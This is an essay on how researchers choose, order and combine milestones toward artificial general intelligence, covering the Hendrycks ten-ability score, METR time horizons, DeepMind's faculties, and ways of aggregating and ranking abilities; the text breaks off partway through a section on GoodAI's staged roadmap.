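# Milestones on the way to artificial general intelligence: choosing them, ordering them, and judging what remains

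## What it means to measure AI progress by milestones

In artificial intelligence, a milestone is a stated capability or achievement that a system either has or has not reached, such as beating the world chess champion or learning a new job from experience. Researchers, companies and forecasters use lists of milestones to judge how close the field is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive work. They list the abilities that general intelligence seems to need, cross off those that current systems have, and treat the rest as a measure of how far the field still has to go.

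In their essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) chose milestones, ordered them and judged what remained. They started from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which Khoja co-wrote with Hendrycks, Song and others. The paper defines AGI as an AI with at least the cognitive breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides this standard into ten abilities worth ten points each. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 points out of 100, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and none for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that a system far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy.

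Khoja and Hiscott then took the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and asked how large an advance each would need. They thought ordinary research and engineering would be enough for most of them, including vision, hearing, speed and the tendency to state falsehoods confidently. They thought long-term memory storage, which they equate with continual learning (lasting learning from new experience after training), would take a breakthrough about as large as the first "reasoning" models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. Probably nothing on the list, they thought, would need a change as deep as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Khoja then estimated a 50% chance that some company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that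 newer models had made him more confident in those figures.

Other people who draw up such lists get different results. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The post reports no progress by language models on any of the six and concludes that how long AGI will take is hard to predict. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as open problems in April 2026 and later moved his date for AGI to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He gave the list and the date in separate interviews, so he may not have derived one from the other. All three lists include continual learning but have little else in common.

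### Three claims inside the inference

Using a list of milestones to predict when AGI will arrive requires three claims. The division claim is that general intelligence divides into abilities that one can test separately. The order claim is that systems reach those abilities in a sequence that a forecaster can at least partly know in advance. The completeness claim is that a system with every ability on the list is AGI.

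Any of these can hold while the other two fail, as learning French shows. Vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation are separate components that a teacher can test individually, but pupils acquire them in different orders, and one with full marks in all three may still be unable to follow a conversation at normal speed. A textbook's chapters give a reliable order, since nearly everyone masters greetings before the subjunctive, but they are not separate components of fluency, and finishing the book does not make anyone fluent. Following a film, arguing with a landlord and writing a good letter of complaint all draw on the same words and grammar, so they are not separate components either, and people manage them in any order, but anyone who can do all three speaks French.

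In the opening case, the evidence for the division claim comes from people. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built over a century of factor analysis. This statistical method groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. Machine abilities may not group the same way. Brain damage can destroy a person's language and leave mathematics and chess intact, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sees no such clean separation in language models, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). A single entry on the list can also turn out to be several abilities. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* discusses sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. People show it when they learn to drive in a few dozen hours, infer the rule of a puzzle from two examples, or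 settle into a new job, and it is not obvious that these are one skill.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik objects for a different reason. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* she denies that general intelligence exists, in people or machines. Different problems require different abilities, and strength in one can bring weakness in another. The same trait that lets young children learn fast and flexibly makes them poor long-term planners. Someone who accepts this can keep the separate tests but can't assume that the abilities they measure add up to a single general intelligence.

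Khoja and Hiscott need only a weak version of the order claim, because they only have to know which ability is likely to take longest. The scoring makes that choice matter a great deal. Each ability is worth ten points, so a system that stores no long-term memories can score at most 90, and a score above 95 requires more than half marks for memory storage even with full marks for everything else. Their date for AGI therefore cannot come before their date for substantial progress on continual learning. Human intuition is a poor guide to which ability will be hardest. Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988, is that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. For example, computers did complex mathematics long before most robots could fold laundry.

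Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%, so their measure is complete by definition. That is legitimate, but it limits what follows from the score. They leave out physical skills and specialist economic know-how, and they say that the score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify. Because the score is an arithmetic average, exceptional strength in one ability can conceal the complete absence of another, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes. Khoja's threshold of 95 rules out complete absence, but a system with perfect marks in nine abilities could still pass with six points out of ten in memory.

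### From Turing's question to the term AGI

Alan Turing made the first influential substitution of this kind in 1950, six years before researchers debated what to call their new field at the Dartmouth workshop. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he proposed a related but clearer one about whether a machine could pass for a person while exchanging typed messages with a judge. This gave researchers something they could observe, but its value as evidence of thinking depended on how closely the test tracked the original question.

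Chess became the early proxy test for reasoning, meaning an easily scored task that stands in for the ability one cares about. Playing well seemed to require thought, and anyone could see who had won. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, explains that chess misled people because a program can play it excellently by searching through possible moves and rating positions with some rules of thumb, yet reason about nothing else. The essay describes a cycle that followed from such tests, in which someone proposes a task that apparently only an intelligent being could perform, someone else writes a program that performs it, and people who understand the program decide that the task never needed intelligence.

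The term AGI came into use partly because of this disappointment. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had narrowed the field. They wanted to return to broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a slight on everyone else's research.

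The term AGI has since acquired several meanings. OpenAI's charter uses an economic standard, highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Hendrycks and colleagues use a psychological one. Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is, two dimensions that current usage tends to merge. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that when executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test.

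Surveys of AI researchers often use a different target, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The research group AI Impacts defines this in its surveys as the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The choice of target can affect a forecast more than anything else. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, compare the 2023 survey's median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both targets describe fully capable machines, and although full automation also requires employers to deploy them, a 69-year gap is hard to explain by deployment alone. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording one definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

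### Milestones and continuous measures

Researchers can follow progress with a checklist or by placing systems on a scale. Much of the evidence for either comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, which according to Sarma and colleagues often happens within two years of release. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, but they cannot compare its scores with those from the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example of the problem this causes. In 2013 a forecaster could have extended the curve for speech recognition by two years, but could not have learned from it that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

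METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got around the problem by measuring tasks in human working time. Its staff time skilled people on a large collection of mostly software tasks, from a few seconds' work to many hours', and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line relating the chance of success to the length of the task. In its simplest form,

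p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls off with length, and h is the time horizon: the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter, by a factor of 4^(1/β). Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the 50% figures in round numbers: about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026.

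The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single scale. The index and time horizons move together fairly closely. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon.

Scales like these can show a change of pace. A checklist almost never can, because a system that just misses a milestone looks the same on it as one that has made no progress toward it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though perhaps only on tasks whose answers are easy to check. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range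 of 1.3 to 3 times, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. One of the main pieces of evidence was that test scores rose faster from about October 2025.

A scale measures only the abilities its tasks test. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew about 45-fold on Lee's figures, while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Someone watching only the horizon would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. A rising trend line also doesn't show what level would count as AGI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's graph covers only software work, and that succeeding half the time is a low bar when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. A milestone can at least specify the required reliability.

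The choice of tasks also affects how well the results apply outside the test. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR acknowledges its tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, unlike most jobs. Naam compares the benchmark with internal company records, in which models reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted the figure upward, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from the index and METR's chart would have suggested tasks more than thirty times longer. Part of the difference may arise because METR's times reflect generally skilled programmers and a specialist can be up to ten times faster, but Naam estimates that this does not explain all of it.

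A scale can also become too easy for the best models, much as a benchmark saturates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In response, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Leading models can now finish work that takes a person about a week, according to reporting by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result seems more like a milestone not yet reached than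 a point on a curve, and the length of the task would not have predicted it.

Fixing a point on a scale turns it into a milestone. In 2023, Second Thoughts proposed several milestones, including a software project that takes a skilled programmer some number of hours, with the number left blank. Whoever fills it in has to decide what length of task would matter, and why.

### Two uses of a milestone

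According to Second Thoughts, milestones can gauge progress toward real-world effects, and they can focus collective effort on a hard problem, as the X Prizes do by offering money for a stated achievement. A milestone works best as a gauge when people set it before a company's announcement can influence what counts as impressive. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use some milestones as gauges. In their view, planners who assumed a long wait for AGI should revise that assumption if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own.

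These purposes can conflict. Once developers aim at a target, they look for the easiest way to reach it, which may bypass the ability that the target stood for. This made chess a poor gauge of general reasoning, though it was still a useful focus for research because, as Bryson points out, work on games later helped to advance machine intelligence more broadly. Continual learning now serves as both a gauge and a focus. It is GPT-5's lowest score, and Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading companies are putting substantial attention and resources into it. They also describe an existing shortcut, in which a model can appear to have lasting memory by keeping a long record of the current session in its context, but only until the session ends.

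## Dividing general intelligence into milestones

Anyone listing milestones first has to choose how to divide general intelligence. Researchers have divided it into jobs, levels of performance, and mental abilities such as memory and reasoning. Some follow only the steps by which machines might take over AI research. The choice affects how far away AGI looks, because the same system can be near the end of one list and halfway down another.

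### Tasks and jobs

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Jobs are a convenient unit because lists of them already exist, and employers and customers already judge whether someone does them well.

Nilsson wanted engineers to build a single system with modest built-in abilities that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as a person can, rather than automate the jobs one at a time with special-purpose machines. The employment test alone can't distinguish these approaches, because a large enough collection of specialized programs would also automate most paid work. Anyone using it to test for general intelligence has to add a condition about how the system came to do the jobs.

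Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quoted Nilsson's goal with approval and tried to describe what lies between the present and that goal. Their article grew out of a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009. They thought human intelligence was too varied to measure both comprehensively and in fine detail, so they presented seven scenarios as milestones, each a whole situation in which a system would have to use many abilities together.

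Adams and colleagues placed the scenarios on a map with two axes from developmental psychology. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages of childhood, from the infant who learns to search for a hidden object to the adolescent who can reason about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasized what children learn from speech, teachers and the tools of their culture. A scenario's place on the map depends on how much human development it would require. They deliberately drew no fixed route between scenarios, since research groups were starting from very different designs.

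They also set conditions for a fair test, adapted from earlier work by Laird and Wray. For example, the surroundings must contain objects and events that aren't in a fixed library the system already has, and a new task must not require anyone to reprogram the system. IBM's Watson appeared to have broad knowledge when it beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it would not have met the second of these conditions, because moving it to insurance or call-center work would have required significant reprogramming.

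Scenarios are hard to pass with a system that does only one thing well, such as a chess program, but a failure reveals little about its cause. A system that fails a school lesson may have misheard the teacher, forgotten last week's lesson or misunderstood this week's. Partial success is also hard to interpret. Laird and Wray warned that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others without losing the abilities it already had, so a system that passes half the scenarios isn't necessarily halfway to AGI.

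### Stages in automating AI research

AI research has its own lists of milestones, because a machine that could do it might speed up progress on everything else. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected a similar progression. AI tools would first make researchers faster while people still checked everything. Later, AI systems would handle parts of a project while people chose the direction, and eventually the systems would run complete research cycles alone. These stages differ in the share of the work that still needs a person. The scenario *AI 2027* assigns dates to stages like these.

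When the interviewers asked what would count as evidence of rapid acceleration, the most common answer was coding, which came up in eight interviews. One professor would be impressed by 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, because a system that could write that much could also rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use to build AI models. A researcher at a leading company was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours and thought it might be five doublings away. The researcher assumed that each doubling would take four months, which would have put the 40-hour horizon in the spring of 2027, but METR's results from November 2026 suggest that leading models are already near it. Others wanted a single convincing demonstration, such as a system that trains a seven-billion-parameter model on its own, even if it can't do so reliably.

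Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. The coding milestones mostly measure execution, so a system could pass the most popular milestones on this list and still be unable to do what many of the same researchers consider the hardest part of the job.

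Some suggestions did not concern capabilities. One interviewee would watch whether companies keep their most advanced systems for internal use, but a company might do that just because computing power is scarce. Field and colleagues also report a problem that a forecasting researcher raised with "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a response from governments or developers. The more concrete the threshold, the less closely it tracks the danger that people want to detect, and the same trade-off applies to any milestone.

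The interviews show what a small, non-random group of specialists was watching for. The interviewers invited 182 people, and a single author sorted the answers into themes. This way of dividing the problem is also more informative about how fast AI might improve than about how general it is. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a system that can do all of AI research as a separate achievement that could come before or after AGI.

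### Levels of performance

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems somewhat as engineers grade self-driving cars, a comparison that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also makes. They separated two qualities that the phrase "human-level AI" conflates: performance, which is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard.

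Performance has six levels, starting with no AI at Level 0 and "Emerging" at Level 1. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the original table, which lists Siri as narrow and Competent, along with the language models of the time on short essays and simple code.

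The language models of about 2024 reached only Emerging AGI when judged as general systems. The next level, Competent AGI, requires performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. According to *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), this level comes closest to what most people mean by AGI. The standard is demanding because the skilled adults are different people for each task. Someone who matches the median professional translator is unlikely to also match the median accountant and the median programmer. A Competent AGI would have to match skilled adults across most mental work, which no single person can do.

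The percentiles give "human-level" a definite meaning for any one task, but generality is less well defined. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and her colleagues treat systems as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Adding degrees still leaves open how to count tasks. If someone divides programming into fifty tasks and counts remembering a colleague's instructions as one, a language model can pass "most" tasks much more easily. "Most" also allows exceptions, and somebody has to decide whether learning from experience may be one. Morris and her colleagues partly settle this by including the ability to learn new skills among the tasks a general system must handle.

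OpenAI's scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, has five levels that describe roles: chatbots, reasoners, agents that act on a user's behalf, innovators that help with invention, and systems that can do the work of a whole organization. The roles are easy to explain to people outside the field, but the scale has no separate measure of breadth and depends on systems reaching the roles in order. A system that helps to invent something but can't be trusted to act alone for a day would have no clear place on it.

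### Cognitive abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to build the kind of detailed measure that Adams and colleagues had thought unfeasible. They divide the ten points for each ability among narrower abilities. The table gives their scores for the two models they assessed.

| Ability | How the ten points divide | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
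| Reading and writing | Reading, writing, English usage (3 each), letters (1) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction (4), deduction, theory of mind (2 each), planning, adaptation (1 each) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Visual (4), textual, auditory, cross-modal (2 each) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations (4), gist (3), exact recall (3) | 0 | 0 |
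| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency (6), avoiding invented facts (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception (4), generation (3), reasoning (2), scanning (1) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition (4), voice (3), phonetics, rhythm, music (1 each) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten short tests (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points. Ten came from visual and auditory processing, and two more from working memory for images and for combinations of image and sound. So two-fifths of the gain came from abilities that GPT-4, as Hendrycks and colleagues assessed it, could hardly have shown, because it could not perceive images or process audio. Another thirteen points came from mathematics and reasoning. The scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not change.

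The zero for storage covers some ordinary requests that a good assistant could handle without special training. In the sample questions, a system must recall a grocery list, summarize the ending of a novel draft from the day before, or format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week.

The smaller weights matter too. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, half as much as calculus, and the sample question is a travel puzzle about fitting three cities into fourteen days with a limited set of flights. GPT-5 earned that point. The Effective Altruism Forum post on unsolved research problems describes hierarchical planning as one of the great unsolved problems, and someone who holds that view would probably accept GPT-5's score and still consider the problem unsolved.

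Hendrycks and colleagues describe their test as a set of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, using the best questions available at the time. This protects it from saturation, since companies have no fixed set of questions to train on, and evaluators can reword a question to check that a model hasn't memorized the answer. But two careful graders can arrive at different totals, and assessing a new model takes people's time. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still named only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its headline figure of 57% described a year-old model and shouldn't be read as the current distance to AGI.

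### DeepMind's faculties and human baselines

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) also divides general intelligence into abilities. Its co-authors include Morris and Shane Legg, who independently coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001. The paper criticizes earlier measures for missing parts of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with human performance. The second criticism applies particularly to the Hendrycks score. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is much more than a college degree requires, and it isn't clear what a typical graduate would score.

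DeepMind's list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, which require several of the others to work together.

Burnell and colleagues would first give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent organization has checked. They would then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with profiles of hypothetical systems.

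Most people would not beat the median person on all ten faculties. If the ten scores were independent, only about one person in a thousand would. People's abilities tend to go together, which raises the proportion. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would pass. This helps to explain why people disagree about whether a system is at "human level", since a system can fall below the median on some faculties and still have a more even profile than nearly all of its users.

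The two lists also divide abilities differently. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points, but none of them is a separate faculty on DeepMind's list, which, for example, places knowledge of the world under memory. DeepMind does list attention, metacognition and social cognition separately. Hendrycks and colleagues have no entry for metacognition and give two points to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. They give ten points to processing speed, which Burnell and colleagues consider important but leave off their list because it depends partly on hardware.

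About half of GPT-5's score therefore comes from things that DeepMind's list doesn't count separately. There is little reason to expect GPT-5 to score near 57 on DeepMind's tests, though it wouldn't necessarily do badly. DeepMind says the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps, so the faculties that distinguish the two lists are, for now, the hardest to measure.

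Researchers also disagree about what exactly to test. Hendrycks and colleagues think that very long contexts hide a model's lack of lasting memory, and that search engines hide its tendency to invent facts. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies rarely disclose how the parts work and because people use the whole system. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. An assistant that writes notes to itself and reads them the next day might earn points for memory if the whole system is tested, but a grader who follows Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably refuse them.

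### Turning ten scores into one

The Hendrycks score is an average, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. There are stricter ways to combine scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n scores from s₁ to sₙ,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory storage gets 90% from the ordinary average and 0% from both the geometric mean and the minimum.

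GPT-5's geometric mean is also 0%, because of its zero for storage. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces each zero with one millionth of a full score to keep the calculation from breaking down. A replacement a million times smaller would have given about 4%, and nothing about GPT-5 determines which figure is correct. The same choice affects the measure he recommends, which averages M(p) over exponents from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

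Near zero, the geometric mean also exaggerates small improvements. Suppose a new model scored 1% on storage and matched GPT-5 on everything else. Its ordinary average would be 0.1 percentage points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 39%. If it scored 30% on storage, a case Fourati considers, the average would reach 60% and the geometric mean 54%. A forecaster who followed the geometric mean would see years without progress, a sudden leap, and then slow improvement, even if memory had been improving steadily.

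Scores from the strict methods also depend on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scores zero on at least one narrower ability within seven of the ten broad ones, including adaptation within reasoning and musical judgment within hearing. Taking a geometric mean within each broad ability as well would give it zero on all seven. The strict methods would also give a blind professor zero for visual processing and therefore zero overall, even though the professor clearly has general intelligence. A good way of combining the scores has to treat some gaps as more serious than others, which neither the average nor the minimum does.

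### How abilities support one another

Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that Hendrycks and colleagues treat intelligence as a flat checklist when it is closer to what philosophers of science call a homeostatic property cluster. The properties in such a cluster tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Biological species are the standard example. Their members vary but share many traits, and common ancestry and reproduction maintain the resemblance. Reynolds thinks a person's abilities support one another in the same way. For example, someone whose working memory is under strain can direct attention more carefully or rely on what they already know.

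On this view, a list of scores leaves out how the abilities relate to each other. A slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, but a system that can't retain anything can't build on its experience, however fast it is. Giving speed and storage ten points each hides this difference. Reynolds proposes weighting each ability by how central it is, using evidence from human intelligence tests and a judgment about which abilities the others depend on.

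His own sample weights do not solve the problem, though. He gives reasoning 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and long-term memory storage only 7%. The system with nine perfect abilities and no storage would then score 93%, three points higher than under equal weights. Applying the sample weights to the published scores raises GPT-5 from 57% to 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%.

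This is because Reynolds relies on psychologists' measurements of how strongly differences in one ability correlate with differences in general performance. Nearly everyone can form new long-term memories, so this ability may do relatively little to explain why some people score higher than others, even though losing it would be devastating. Reynolds acknowledges that his evidence is correlational and would prefer experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure what happens to the rest. Such experiments would be a much better basis for the weights.

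He also objects to testing a system only once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow, the first score depended on something in the session that did not last. Reynolds suggests retesting after delays and without outside aids, to check whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths, retains what it has learned, and corrects its own mistakes. His index for the pattern uses correlations, which don't reflect the overall level of the scores. A model whose scores all fell by half would still count as perfectly stable, so evaluators would need to report the scores as well.

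Hendrycks and colleagues can concede much of this without giving up their definition. They already say that their ten abilities depend on one another, and they compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They describe equal weights as one reasonable choice among several. They also recommend publishing the full profile along with the total, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storage would, they say, suffer from a kind of amnesia.

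They have another reply, which I think is logically stronger. Their definition places AGI at 100%, where every method of combining the scores gives the same answer. A system with full marks in everything has an average, a geometric mean and a minimum of 100%, whatever the weights.

 

The dispute is therefore about how to measure the remaining distance. It matters to anyone who sets a lower threshold, as Khoja did when he forecast a score above 95.

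### Whether human test theory carries over to machines

Both lists of abilities come from the study of people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general factor, g, to account for it. In a typical set of mental tests given to people, one factor explains 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real cause, such as the efficiency of the brain, or only a summary of many overlapping processes.

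Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models by treating them as test takers and benchmarks as test questions. He collected the published scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the eight benchmarks with the most shared data, every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Among the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores.

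Taken at face value, this would mean that machines have a more unified intelligence than people do, and that the ten scores mostly measure the same thing. Krakauer gives good reasons for caution. Psychologists test people who are more or less independent of one another, whereas companies design each model to improve on the last, so early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate among children of mixed ages because both increase as children grow up. The models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers work to raise scores on these same benchmarks.

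The pattern may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A second factor seemed to separate models that are good at long chains of reasoning from those that are good at recalling a wide range of facts. The 64% figure is based on four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change. If more data confirm it, the case for measuring abilities separately will be stronger for recent models than for earlier ones.

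This kind of analysis can't detect an ability that every model lacks, even with more data, because it relies on differences between test-takers' scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage, so a factor analysis of the two could not reveal that storage was missing. The method can show how the abilities that models have are related, but it can't produce a complete list of the abilities they need.

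Human tests also rely on a shortcut that doesn't work for machines. Because people's abilities are correlated, a short test can support a guess about things it doesn't measure, and g predicts job performance and educational success fairly well. An employer who learns that an applicant is excellent at mathematics can safely assume that the applicant will remember their first day at work, but GPT-5's full marks for mathematics don't justify a similar assumption about its memory. Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack. They recommend testing systems on the work people want them to do, in addition to measuring their faculties.

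## Putting the milestones in order

People who say milestones toward AGI come in an order may mean any of three things. One capability may require another, as algebra requires arithmetic, or it may be harder than another, or it may have come earlier. A forecaster who confuses these meanings can draw a wrong conclusion from correct dates.

IBM's computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and the champions of *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This order doesn't show that answering quiz questions requires the ability to play chess. It also doesn't show that the quiz was harder, because IBM only started work on Watson, its quiz system, several years after the chess match. Difficulty also depends on the method. Searching through possible moves works very well in chess but would be of little use in a quiz, while the quiz might be easier than chess for a program trained on large amounts of text.

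A forecaster can rule out an order for two milestones only if one depends on the other. If B requires A, then A must arrive before B or at the same time. But A could come before B in every system built so far even if B doesn't require it. When neither milestone depends on the other, a forecaster can still guess that the harder one will come later, provided that developers put similar effort into both. When experts date a list of milestones in surveys, their answers put the milestones in order of time, and may rest on beliefs about difficulty, dependency or where the money will go.

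### Partial orders

An order can leave some pairs of items unranked. Mathematicians call this a partial order, and a dependency graph shows one with an arrow from each capability to those that need it.

A field could reach five milestones, say arithmetic, algebra, speech recognition, chess and folding laundry, in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. If algebra requires arithmetic, 60 remain, because each order with arithmetic before algebra matches one with the two swapped. If calculus replaces chess on the list and requires algebra, the two dependencies form a chain of three milestones, which leaves 20 orders. Only a chain of all five would leave a single order. A forecaster can therefore know several true dependencies and still not know whether laundry will come first or last.

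### A roadmap modelled on childhood

*A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, from the company GoodAI (2016), described a roadmap of partially ordered skills, inspired by Piaget's stages. It treated solving a problem as searching for a solution, and a skill as anything that narrows the search. A newborn trying to reach the airport by trial and error would almost certainly fail, while a child who can already walk and open doors has far fewer possibilities to try. GoodAI therefore wanted a teacher to lead the system from simple skills to complex ones, with each new skill reusing earlier ones.

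The plan had five stages, numbered 0 to 4. At Stage 0, nobody has written any code. At Stage 1, the system has learned nothing but has some built-in abilities, above all accumulating and reusing skills. At Stage 2, it learns simple general skills from its teacher, including a simple language, but doesn't yet need specific facts such as the name of the Czech capital. By Stage 3, the teacher can instruct it in words, and it learns specialized skills and explores on its own. At Stage 4, it can perform as many tasks as most people, at least as accurately.

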